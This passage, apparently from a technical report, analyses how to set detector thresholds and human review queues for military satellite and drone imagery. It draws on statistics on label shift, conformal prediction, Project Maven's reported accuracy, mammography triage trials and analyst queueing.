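The exponential assumption is also outdated. Weinberg, who worked for Australia's defence science agency, explains that it fitted the coarse radars of the 1960s, but that sharper radars pick up many more strong spikes in sea clutter. In such clutter, the classical designs either lose their constant false-alarm rate or become much less sensitive. CFAR is still in use. *StreamAZ* (2026), for example, applies cell averaging to find ships while the radar image is still being formed, line by line. But according to *HARBOR* (2026), CFAR performs poorly in dense traffic, and neural networks have substantially improved ship detection.

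### When targets become rarer or commoner

A change in the base rate leaves the detector's hit rate and false-positive rate alone, but it makes the probabilities attached to its detections wrong. If those probabilities were right at the old base rate, the correction is simple:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a target at the new base rate / odds at the old one)

Suppose a supplier calibrated the detector on a test set in which half the tiles contained a vehicle, and the detector gives a tile a probability of 70%, or odds of 2.33 to 1. In the army's squares, where the odds before scanning are 1 to 999, the corrected probability is 0.23%, so an analyst who saw "70%" on the screen would be badly misled.

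The best threshold also changes with the number of vehicles. If an offensive raises that number from 100 to 1,000 and a miss remains equally serious, the threshold should fall from 2.16 to about 1.39. The detector then finds about 947 of the 1,000 vehicles and produces about 8,180 false positives.

The army seldom knows the new base rate, but it can estimate it without labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the detector's known error rates. With two classes, their method reduces to

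base rate = (share of tiles flagged − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

On an ordinary day the detector flags 1,625 tiles, or 1.625%. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 1.546% and dividing by 0.785 gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. The method works even with an inaccurate detector, provided that its detection and false-positive rates differ and that vehicles and empty ground look the same as when those rates were measured.

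That condition does not hold in snow, where the share of flagged tiles rises to 4.94% and the formula gives a base rate of 4.3%, or about 4,300 vehicles when only 100 are present. Even in good weather, the estimate is unreliable when targets are rare, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate changes it by about 127 vehicles, more than are present.

An older procedure, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the probabilities directly. It starts from the old base rate, corrects every tile's probability, takes the average as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls this one of the two leading approaches, but notes that it needs a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate classifier. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at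 Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling, a popular calibration method that adjusts all the probabilities with a single number, left a systematic bias in the average probability, which the procedure relies on.

These methods share an assumption that tends to fail in war. When more vehicles arrive, they are often different vehicles, parked differently. An army would do better to estimate its base rate from other intelligence, where it has any, and use the formula as a check.

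### How many local labels the army needs

With labelled local images, the army can recalibrate directly. An engineer groups tiles by stated probability, checks how many in each group contain a vehicle, and fits a new curve from scores to probabilities. In the example, a tile with a score of 3 had an 8.3% chance of containing a vehicle before the snow and has a 2.2% chance afterwards. Without local labels, the display would still show 8.3%.

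Conformal prediction uses the same labels to set a threshold that bounds an error rate, without assuming anything about the shape of the score curves. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes the general method, which the army could apply to vehicles alone. To miss at most 20% of them, it would collect n local vehicles that the detector never trained on, rank their scores from highest to lowest, and set the threshold at the score in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 vehicles, that is the 80th score. A new vehicle's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps above, between and below the old scores. Since 80 of those gaps lie above the threshold, the detector has an 80% chance of detecting the vehicle.

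The smallest number of vehicles that can support such a bound is 1/m − 1, where m is the highest acceptable miss rate, so a 20% limit needs four vehicles, a 10% limit nine and a 1% limit 99. It is safer to collect more, because the bound holds only on average over all the sets of vehicles the army might have collected. With nine vehicles and a 10% limit, the threshold is the lowest of the nine scores, and about one such set in seven will give a true hit rate below 80%. With 99 vehicles and a 20% limit, the true hit rate will be between about 72% and 87% for 19 sets in 20.

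About a hundred local vehicles is therefore a sensible minimum, and the army's ten squares contain only that many. Analysts labelling tiles at random would have to go through almost all 100,000 to find them. Empty tiles are easier to find, and analysts need at least 66 of them to bound the false-positive rate at 1.5%, or about 6,300 to measure it to within a fifth of its value.

The bound also requires the old and new vehicles to be exchangeable, meaning that their order of arrival carries no information. War breaks this in several ways:

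- The enemy repaints, covers or replaces its vehicles after the army has collected its images.
- The army's labelled vehicles are mostly ones that somebody managed to find, so they score higher than the rest and push the threshold too high.
- Vehicles in one convoy share the same light, ground and paint, so a hundred of them tell the army much less than a hundred from different places.

A change in the number of vehicles does not by itself invalidate this threshold, which depends only on vehicle scores. Methods that give one guarantee for all classes together are less robust to such changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee failed when only the mix of classes in a test set changed. It recommends reweighting the calibration data when the new mix is known.

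*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that a valid guarantee need not hold for any particular subgroup. If a fifth of the vehicles stand under trees, an overall hit rate of 80% may mean 95% in the open and 20% under the trees. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a method that gave a list of candidate categories for each satellite image, out of 62, and was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. It did so 88.6% of the time overall, but Asia and Europe were harder than the other regions. The lists were also long, with a median of about seven categories.

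### When targets look different

If the vehicles themselves look unfamiliar, lowering the threshold to compensate adds a very large number of false positives. Suppose the detector in the example is set to find 70% of vehicles, with about 660 false positives a day, and a change in the vehicles' appearance reduces the share it finds to 30%. Lowering the threshold until it finds 70% again would produce about 7,700 false positives a day.

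The army may not notice that the detector's hit rate has fallen. At the threshold of 2.16, a fall from 80% to 30% shortens the queue of 1,625 tiles by only 50, and chance alone shortens it by that much about one day in ten. Analysts would see confirmed vehicles drop from 80 to 30 a day, but they would see the same drop if most of the vehicles had driven away. The base-rate formula wrongly attributes the drop to vehicles leaving and estimates that about 36 remain. An army that raised its threshold to match that estimate would find only about 19 of the 100 vehicles still there. To tell the two cases apart, the army would need to search tiles that the detector did not flag.

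*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that tests of monitoring software should measure how long the software takes to raise an alarm, as well as how often its alarms are right. The delay may matter more than the accuracy for an army in the first days of a war.

Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that unfamiliar scenes still severely reduce detectors' performance. In the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, a competition in mapping damaged buildings, teams trained detectors on an optical image from before each disaster and a radar image from after it. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on new images of familiar disasters with scores on two disasters absent from the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. Scores are given as mean average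 precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards correct outlines as well as correct damage labels. The leading teams on familiar disasters scored 70% to 86% lower on the unfamiliar ones, and the top team's score fell from 0.513 to 0.069. A standard baseline fell from 0.184 to 0.021.

The winning method adjusted its thresholds to each scene and retrained on its own confident predictions for the new disasters, but it still scored only 0.182. Threshold adjustment was one of several techniques it used, so the result does not show how much the adjustment contributed, only that it did not close the gap. The ranking of teams also changed a great deal between the two tests, so a buyer could not have used results from the old places to pick the best detector for the new ones. Damage is harder to recognise than a vehicle, so these figures probably overstate how much performance an army would lose when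 detecting parked tanks.

The most relevant work on vehicles is *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory. The researchers adapted car detectors to new regions, using aerial images from New Zealand and Utah. Each image from the new region needed only one label, for whether it contained a vehicle. They tuned an image generator on both the original and new regions, used it to produce artificial local scenes with every vehicle marked, and trained the detector on those scenes. This improved average precision by 4% to 23% over training on the original region alone. They also found it hard to choose a single confidence threshold for the automatic labels, because the right value can vary between datasets.

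Simpler fixes have done poorly. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tested software that outlines shadows in overhead images of cities it had not trained on. Matching the brightness of the new images to the training city made the results worse in all nine combinations of model and city. The models failed because of learned patterns of texture and shape as well as brightness, which no simple offset could correct. Rewording the request does not make general-purpose detectors work well on aerial images either. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* attributes their failure partly to training on ground-level photographs, from which they learned to recognise cars by features such as wheels, which are hidden from above.

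Models for other sensors and tasks show the same weakness. Land-cover models degraded "catastrophically" between climate zones in *A large-scale climate-aware satellite image dataset for domain adaptive land-cover semantic segmentation* (2026). *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial shifts between infrared drone datasets, although infrared depends less on light. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports a clear gap between a model's results on images from its training datasets and on images from a different satellite mission, Kanyini. A satellite operator therefore can't assume a detector will transfer to a new camera, even over the same ground.

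### Maven's reported accuracy by terrain

The public figures for Project Maven's accuracy are dated. They come from Katrina Manson's Bloomberg report of late February 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) includes the report's opening scene, an exercise at Fort Liberty in 2020. Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps, and that it was less accurate outside the deserts that dominated its training images.

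In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, gives the starting accuracy as 70%, in Afghanistan. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Scores began to recover after the Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain their detectors. Manson said this "took time".

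None of these accounts defines accuracy, which could mean the hit rate, precision or the share of objects named correctly. Nobody has published the thresholds or the test sets. The figures support the claim that terrain made a very large difference, but figures from different tests cannot be reliably compared. All the figures describe Maven's detectors, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that combines the detectors' output with many other sources.

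In Ukraine, two of the changes described above occurred together. Snow altered the background, which a higher threshold could partly have handled, while damaged tanks were a new kind of object that required new training images. The eventual remedy was retraining, which was slow because the images had to be labelled. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, a hundred times as many as the army in the example needs to set a threshold.

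Manson told The Wire China that a large effort since 2023 to photograph Chinese ships has produced a detector that can recognise a Chinese destroyer, and that officials demonstrated it to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. She also said that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", but gave no number. Current detectors may be much better than those of 2022, but there are no public figures to check this against.

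### When the enemy adapts

Unlike snow, an opponent can react to the army's threshold. Camouflage shifts the curve for real targets toward lower scores, and decoys add high scores to the curve for non-targets. Raising the threshold is a poor response to decoys, because it removes real vehicles from the queue as readily as decoys that score the same. Lowering it to counter camouflage also works poorly because, as explained earlier, false positives multiply long before the lost hits return.

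Testers have begun to account for difficult field conditions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses images from a European defence project, filmed at military and testing sites in France and Norway, that include bad weather, small objects and camouflage. Such images are useful for testing a detector against concealment methods the testers anticipated, but they don't show how it would handle new methods an enemy adopts.

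A more basic difficulty is that every statistical method in this section relies on recent data. CFAR uses neighbouring cells, the base-rate formula uses old error rates, and conformal thresholds use last month's vehicles. As Goldfarb and Lindsay expect, an opponent will try to make next month's data different. The army can update its thresholds sooner by collecting labels continuously and giving each local threshold an expiry date. Until new labels arrive, it may have to stop using the detector in an area and have people search the most important tiles themselves.

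## Choosing which images go to a human analyst

A detector with one threshold has to label every tile as target or non-target, even when the evidence is nearly balanced. In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should withhold an answer. The rule assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and some fraction t to a withheld answer. If the classifier's best answer has a probability q of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − q, so the classifier should withhold it whenever 1 − q is more than t. At t = 0.1, it answers only when q is at least 90%. With two classes, it withholds an answer when the probability of a target lies between t and 1 − t.

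Chow's rule applies the same penalty whenever the classifier declines to decide, and it does not specify what happens to the case afterwards. In image review, a human analyst has to examine those images and may also get them wrong.

### The two-threshold policy

When a person reviews the refused cases, those cases form the review band described earlier, between the threshold for discarding a tile and the threshold for accepting it. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out how to set the two thresholds when people can review only a fixed number of items. They simulated 10,000 items at a time and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. With a fifth of the items under review, the best pair reached an F1 of about 93%. Reviewing more items kept helping, but by less and less. Precision rose steeply with the first few reviews and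 then levelled off, while the hit rate climbed more slowly.

They also applied the method to their company's software for matching database records, where F1 passed 98.5% with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. But they had no correct answers for those records, so they calculated F1 from the software's own probabilities, assuming these were right.

The simulations make the same assumption about probabilities, and they also assume that the reviewer never errs. Muric and Minton made the second assumption deliberately, to keep the effect of the thresholds visible, and leave fallible reviewers to later work. An army has to account for reviewers' errors. Even in the simulations with the fewest positives, about a third of the items were positive, whereas only one tile in a thousand holds a vehicle in the army's ten squares. An analyst's queue will be almost entirely empty tiles, and the analyst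 could mistakenly report a vehicle in any of them.

### Setting the band for a reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose an analyst confirms a share h of the targets she opens and wrongly confirms a share f of the non-targets. Each review costs r, a miss costs M and a false positive costs F. For a tile with probability p of holding a target, the average costs are:

- discard: pM
- accept: (1 − p)F
- review: r + p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)fF

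The lower threshold is the probability at which discarding and reviewing cost the same, and the upper threshold is the one at which accepting and reviewing do:

lower = (r + fF)/(hM + fF)

upper = ((1 − f)F − r)/((1 − h)M + (1 − f)F)

If either kind of error is as bad as 100 reviews (M = F = 100 and r = 1), and the analyst has a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the lower threshold is 6/85, or about 7%, and the upper is 94/115, or about 82%. The hit and false-positive rates here are illustrative, and measured rates vary a great deal.

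A perfect reviewer, with h = 1 and f = 0, would be sent every tile with a probability from 1% to 99%, which is Chow's rule with t = 0.01. In the army's squares, that band contains about 1,230 tiles a day, compared with about 200 in the band for the fallible analyst. Assuming a perfect reviewer therefore makes the queue about six times as long as it should be.

The analyst's time has little effect on which images she should review. If her reviews took no time, the lower threshold would fall only from 7.1% to 5.9%, because below 5.9% the harm from her false positives outweighs the benefit of her correct detections. Above the upper threshold, she rejects real vehicles too often to be worth consulting.

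Treating a miss as more serious lowers both thresholds. With M = 1,000, the band for analyst review runs from about 0.7% to 32%. A tile at 35% is therefore accepted without review, because it may well contain a vehicle and an analyst who overlooks one vehicle in five could wrongly reject it. This holds only if F = 100 is still right. If a false report could get people killed, F is far above 100 and the upper threshold goes back up.

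### Rare targets and a limited number of looks

The width of the band depends on how many tiles an army's analysts have time to open. Suppose the limit is about 1,600 tiles a day. The army accepts every tile that scores above 3.80, which gives it 21 vehicles and 7 false positives. It sends the tiles that score between 2.16 and 3.80 to analysts. There are about 1,600 of these, and they contain 59 vehicles. It discards the other 98,400 tiles, which contain 20 vehicles, without human review.

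| Tiles reviewed a day | Lower threshold | Vehicles in the queue | Vehicles discarded unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.68 | 41 | 37 |
| 1,600 | 2.16 | 59 | 20 |
| 3,200 | 1.86 | 66 | 13 |

Returns diminish quickly, as they did in the simulations. A quarter of the queue contains 41 of its 59 vehicles, and doubling that share adds only seven more, or one for every 230 extra tiles.

Hardly any of the ambiguous tiles have a probability near 50% of containing a vehicle. Only 3.7% of the queue contains a vehicle, and more than nine tiles in ten have a probability below 10%. Among all 100,000 tiles, about 16 fall between 40% and 60%. When targets are rare, an ambiguous tile is mostly one that probably contains nothing, but with less certainty than the rest.

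Automatic acceptance saves the army only 28 of more than 1,600 reviews. It gets those detections to their users sooner and prevents an analyst from wrongly rejecting about four of the 21 real vehicles among them, but it also lets seven false positives through. Saving labour does not justify skipping the review of any detection that could lead to an attack.

At the same hit rate and false-positive rate as before, analysts confirm 47 of the 59 vehicles in the queue but also wrongly confirm 77 empty tiles. With the accepted tiles included, the army's reports contain 68 vehicles and 84 false positives. The detector alone, with a single threshold set to find 68 vehicles, would produce nearly 600 false positives. But more than half the army's reports are still wrong, even though analysts checked most of them.

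The band of scores from 2.16 to 3.80 is too wide for this analyst, however misses, false alarms and her time are weighted. Even if her time is given no weight, the odds of a target at the top of a justified band can be at most h(1 − f)/(f(1 − h)) times the odds at the bottom, where h is her hit rate and f her false-alarm rate. That limit is 76 here, but the odds rise 137-fold across the band. At the bottom of the queue, a tile she has confirmed has only about a one in ten chance of holding a vehicle. The army should raise the lower threshold or have someone recheck her confirmations.

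### Finding contested images

The discussion so far assumes that the detector's probabilities are accurate. Choosing tiles by low confidence needs no extra computation, since the scores already exist, and it works where they are well calibrated. But it misses the detector's confident mistakes. A vehicle under a new kind of camouflage net may score 0.5, well within the range of discarded tiles, and the army lacks the resources to adjust the band enough to send it to an analyst.

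A second detector may catch what the first one missed. If two detectors have the same 80% hit rate and 1.5% false-positive rate, and their errors are unrelated, both flag 64 vehicles and only about 24 empty tiles, so agreement is strong evidence of a vehicle. Only one detector flags another 32 vehicles and about 3,040 empty tiles. Sending all of these to analysts would create a queue twice as long as the army can handle, and only about 1% of the tiles would contain vehicles. Both detectors miss the remaining four vehicles. However, detectors trained on the same images will share many of their errors, which makes agreement much weaker evidence. If they shared all their errors, they would never disagree, and the second detector would add nothing. A second sensor is likely to help more than a second network trained on the same images.

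Software can also measure how much a tile differs from the training images. This matters because detectors scored much lower on unfamiliar scenes in the BRIGHT Challenge. But the measure is a poor way to rank single tiles. After the first snow, nearly every tile is unfamiliar, whether or not it holds vehicles. The measure is more useful as a sign that the army should stop relying on the detector across a whole area.

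These three methods all estimate how far to trust the machine, but learned deferral also estimates whether the human would do better. A rule trained on cases that both have judged sends a new case to the analyst when she is more likely to be right. If the machine is equally uncertain about a SAR tile of a dense city and a photograph of a farmyard, the rule might send her only the photograph, because she can't read the SAR tile either. Mozannar and Sontag published an influential version in 2020, in which the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together, and later methods choose among several experts.

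The rule is hard to apply because it needs images for which the army knows the truth and also has an analyst's judgement, made without seeing the machine's answer. It needs new images when the analysts or the terrain change. An army that struggles to collect images of a hundred local vehicles to set a threshold will struggle more to collect these. Muric and Minton also cite a proof that finding the best combination is computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear models. For most units, most of the queue should probably be tiles on which the machine has low confidence, with some places kept for tiles on which two sensors disagree.

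### A second person only where the first disagrees with the machine

The army still has to deal with 77 false confirmations. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use a second analyst without adding much work. A person and a machine judge the same case independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides.

Write H for the probability that a person is right and A for the probability that the machine is. If errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

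HA + H²(1 − A) + (1 − H)AH

and it needs, on average, 2 − [HA + (1 − H)(1 − A)] people per case. With H and A both at 80%, it is right 89.6% of the time and uses 1.32 people. A majority vote of three people, calling the third only to break a tie, is exactly as accurate but uses 2.32.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of judgements, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It beat the three-person vote in all six, by 2 to 10 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It was less accurate than the machine alone in all six, because the machines were better than the people, and human and machine errors overlapped too much for the people to make up the difference. The tree's advantage over the machine alone is therefore that a human approves every decision, with a modest loss of accuracy, which is useful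 where human approval is required anyway, as in targeting.

The tree needs a human judgement on every case, so the army can't run it on 100,000 tiles, but it can run it on the queue. Every tile there has a probability below 50%, so the machine's vote is always "no target", and the tree reduces to a second analyst checking every tile the first confirms. That takes about 124 extra checks a day. If the two analysts' errors are independent, the second check reduces false positives from 77 to 4, but also reduces the number of vehicles confirmed from 47 to 38.

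### Human alone or machine alone

An analyst who knows the machine's score is no longer an independent check, and she may also use the score badly. The best evidence on this is an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), in which 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without a machine's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

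The average combines two opposite effects. Predictions helped radiologists when the machine gave a condition a very low probability and hurt when the probability was intermediate. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both were based largely on the same X-ray. When the predicted probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates, but correct reasoning would have lowered them.

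Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case. Radiologists working alone did better than the machine where it was uncertain, which is an assumption of the two-threshold policy. If a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, the machine should decide almost everything. If it cost enough, people should be involved in about half the cases, usually without seeing the machine's prediction. On this evidence, an army should send contested tiles to its analysts without showing them the machine's score.

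These results call for caution because the "correct" diagnosis was the pooled opinion of five specialists, who may share blind spots with the radiologists under test. The algorithm also dates from 2019, and a stronger one would leave fewer cases on which people do better. Still, the clinical history did improve accuracy, and an analyst's equivalent is last week's image of the same place or a report of an intercepted radio message. Some of what she contributes to a contested tile comes from such material, so she should receive it with the tile.

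### Machine triage in mammography

Breast screening offers the strongest field evidence on sorting images by machine, because a very large number of women are screened, cancer is rare among them (about six per thousand) and doctors later learn of many missed cancers. In many European programmes two radiologists read every examination.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software worked much like a two-threshold policy. It tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and if a radiologist judged an examination normal that it had scored as highly suspicious, it displayed an alert prompting the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called slightly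 fewer women back for further tests. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer.

Radiologists also read the examinations with the normal tag and found 45 cancers among 262,055 of them, or 1.6% of all the cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, with 15% fewer women called back. But the study was observational, radiologists chose when to use the software, and the 45 exclude any cancers that nobody noticed. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of them used the software and 2.3 when neither did, so the tag may have made them look less carefully, though the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

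In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result for nearly 106,000 women. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per thousand women between screening rounds in the group with the software, against 1.76 in the group with two readers for everyone. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out any large increase in missed cancers. The hit rate was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Reading work fell by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

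According to the review, whoever chooses the triage threshold determines the size of such a saving, so it should not be treated as a property of the software. The effect on the number of women called back also varied, from a 20% fall in Denmark to a 13% rise in Spain. The review attributes this variation to where programmes set their thresholds and how they settled disagreements.

Neither study discarded an image unseen, which is the important limit for an army. The Swedish trial shows that a machine can select which images need a second reader. The German calculation is closer to the army's policy, but it would still leave people reading 43% of examinations, while the army's analysts open 1.6% of tiles. If they could open 43%, the detector in the example would leave about one vehicle every four days in unopened tiles, instead of 20 a day. The mammography results support wide review bands,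 but not one as narrow as the army's.

Programmes can also use the machine only to add cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the software's result. Any examination the software scored above a set level went to their joint conference, even if both had judged it normal. Because people still read everything, this protects against the machine's misses but saves no reading, so an army would have enough analysts to do it only for a few important places, such as a known launch site.

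### When people and machines fail on the same images

Sending uncertain cases to people makes sense only if people do better on them than the machine does. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did. Other experiments suggest that whether people do better depends on why the machine is uncertain.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, accepted a classifier's confident answers and let members of the public judge the rest. This raised accuracy over the machine alone by 2.1 points on everyday objects, averaged over four classifiers, but by only 0.02 points on bird species. The participants could recognise the everyday objects but not the birds. An analyst who has never studied the enemy's air-defence vehicles is in the same position as the participants who judged birds.

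Poor image quality is a harder problem. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, analysed judgements of photographs with artificial noise. People beat the machines when the noise was mild, but most of the machines beat the people when it was heavy. The machines were older image classifiers, so current ones might lead by more. Sending the noisiest pictures to a person would have given them to the weaker judge. But adding a person's answer to those of one or two machines always improved accuracy, even at the higher noise level, because the person made different mistakes. For images like these, the army should weigh both judgements together rather than let the analyst's replace the machine's.

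Mammography shows how much the errors of software and human readers can overlap. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, software gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of those that came to light between screenings. If the software's errors were unrelated to the radiologists', the two figures should be about equal. Some of the later cancers had probably left nothing to see. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that radiologists who went back to 119 such cases found no visible sign of cancer in 69% of them, even with hindsight. Military images have the same limit when, for example, a vehicle is inside a barn. Still, the software rated 44.5% of the later cancers as highly suspicious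 after radiologists had passed them, so the overlap is far from complete.

The formulas for the review band assume that the analyst is equally accurate on every tile. Suppose that on blurred tiles her hit rate falls to 50% and her false-positive rate rises to 20%. At the original prices, the band shrinks from 7–82% to 30–61%. If all the army's tiles were that blurred and the detector's scores remained reliable, only about 30 a day would be worth sending to her, instead of 200. Choosing tiles by low confidence alone therefore sends her the wrong ones whenever blur caused the low confidence.

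### Another look by the aircraft

An army can often send an aircraft back for another look at an object. In *Optimal Human-Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation*, Kalyanam, Pachter and colleagues (2016) built a system that uses this option. A drone flew over a series of objects, and a human operator classified each as a true or false target. Software then decided whether a second pass was worthwhile and chose the height and angle for it.

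This reverses the usual roles, since the person does the recognising and the machine selects what she looks at. The researchers measured her error rates under different viewing conditions beforehand, so that the software could weigh a poor first view against the limited number of passes available. With the system, her false-positive rate was 5% and her miss rate was 12%, both significantly lower than without it. The result comes from a single operator, so it demonstrates the method but does not show how much an ordinary crew would gain.

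The costs from the review formulas show when the aircraft should make a second pass. Suppose a second pass costs as much as 20 analyst looks, including the analyst's time, and gives her a clear enough view for a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-positive rate. With either error still costing 100, the average total is 21 + 4p for a tile with probability p. An ordinary look costs 6 + 15p for a clear tile, which is less at every probability, and 21 + 30p for a blurred tile, which is more at any probability above zero. The aircraft should therefore go back for blurred tiles with a probability between about 22% and 76%, and leave clear tiles to the analyst however uncertain the detector is.

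To apply this, the army has to record why a tile is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. Software can estimate blur, cloud and viewing angle from the image and the flight data. A sharp picture of something that could be either a launcher or a crane should go to an analyst, along with whatever else the army knows about the site.

Second passes also have limits. The vehicle may have left, or the noise of the aircraft may have sent it under cover. Over defended territory, another pass risks losing the drone, and a satellite can return only when its orbit allows. The new picture also has to fix whatever made the first one inadequate. Tree cover that hid a vehicle from directly above will hide it again from the same angle, so the software in the experiment chose the viewing angle as well as the object.

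## Analyst throughput and the design of the review screen

At 30 seconds a tile, the 1,600 tiles in the army's review band take about 13 hours of analyst time each day. A single threshold with a 95% hit rate would flag nearly 8,900 tiles, or 74 hours of work, and reviewing all 100,000 tiles would take 833 hours. If an analyst spends six hours of each shift looking at images, the army needs three analysts a day for the review band, 13 for the single threshold and 139 for all the tiles.

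### Why waiting time climbs

These totals don't show how long each tile waits. Suppose tiles arrive at random moments around the clock and one analyst is always on duty, so that she can open at most 2,880 a day. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before she opens a tile is

wait = time per tile × u/(1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that she is busy.

| Tiles a day | Share of time busy | Average wait |
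|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 56% | 38 seconds |
| 2,300 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 2,590 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 2,740 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 2,850 | 99% | 48 minutes |

Between 90% and 99%, a tenth more tiles makes the wait more than ten times as long. Tiles arrive in clusters, and the analyst works off each cluster in the quiet spells that follow. The busier she is, the fewer quiet spells she has, and she can't use a quiet minute at dawn to open a tile that arrives at noon. (The model assumes that some looks take much longer than others. If every look took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long but would climb just as steeply.)

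The queue keeps growing if more than 2,880 tiles arrive a day. When snow falls and the army leaves its thresholds unchanged, the review band rises to about 4,900 tiles a day, or 41 hours of work, so the backlog grows by about 17 hours every day.

Tiles wait less when analysts share a queue. If two analysts are each busy 90% of the time, a tile waits 4.5 minutes if each has her own queue, but only about two minutes if they share one, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

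Waits are longer for satellite imagery because it arrives in batches. If all 1,600 tiles come from one morning pass, a single analyst opens the last of them more than 13 hours later, although she is busy only 56% of the day. Four analysts would finish in three hours and 20 minutes. An army that needs answers quickly therefore has to employ enough analysts to review the whole batch quickly, even though they will have little to do later in the day.

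### What happens to the tiles nobody opens

Suppose the analysts have time for only 800 of the 1,600 tiles and open the highest-scoring ones first. The other 800 contain about eight vehicles, and the army has three ways to deal with them:

- If it drops them, it loses the eight vehicles, exactly as if it had raised the lower threshold from 2.16 to 2.43.
- If it keeps them for the next day, it starts that day with 2,400 tiles. After a week at this rate, the backlog is 5,600 tiles, and many of the vehicles in it will have moved.
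- If it accepts them by default, it reports the eight vehicles along with about 790 false positives.

Whoever configures the software decides what happens to tiles that no analyst reviews, perhaps without noticing. Accepting them by default is the most dangerous setting, because the resulting reports look as if an analyst had reviewed them. Any tile that goes forward without review should carry the label "not reviewed".

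The default also explains a surprising result about human review. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulated computer events, 2% of which were attacks. Three detectors together flagged 98.4% of the attacks and 14.3% of the harmless events. An analyst then reviewed a share of these alerts, recognising 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless events as attacks. The system acted automatically on every alert she did not review.

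As the reviewed share rose from 12% to 100%, false positives fell from 12.6% of harmless events to 0.7%, but detections fell from 97.1% of attacks to 88.5%. In 10,000 events with 200 attacks, full review produces roughly 1,165 fewer false positives than 12% review but misses 17 more attacks.

Detections fall as review increases because a review can only remove an alert that the system would otherwise have acted on. If the system dropped unreviewed alerts instead of acting on them, more review would catch more attacks, about 11% at the lower level of review and 89% at the higher one.

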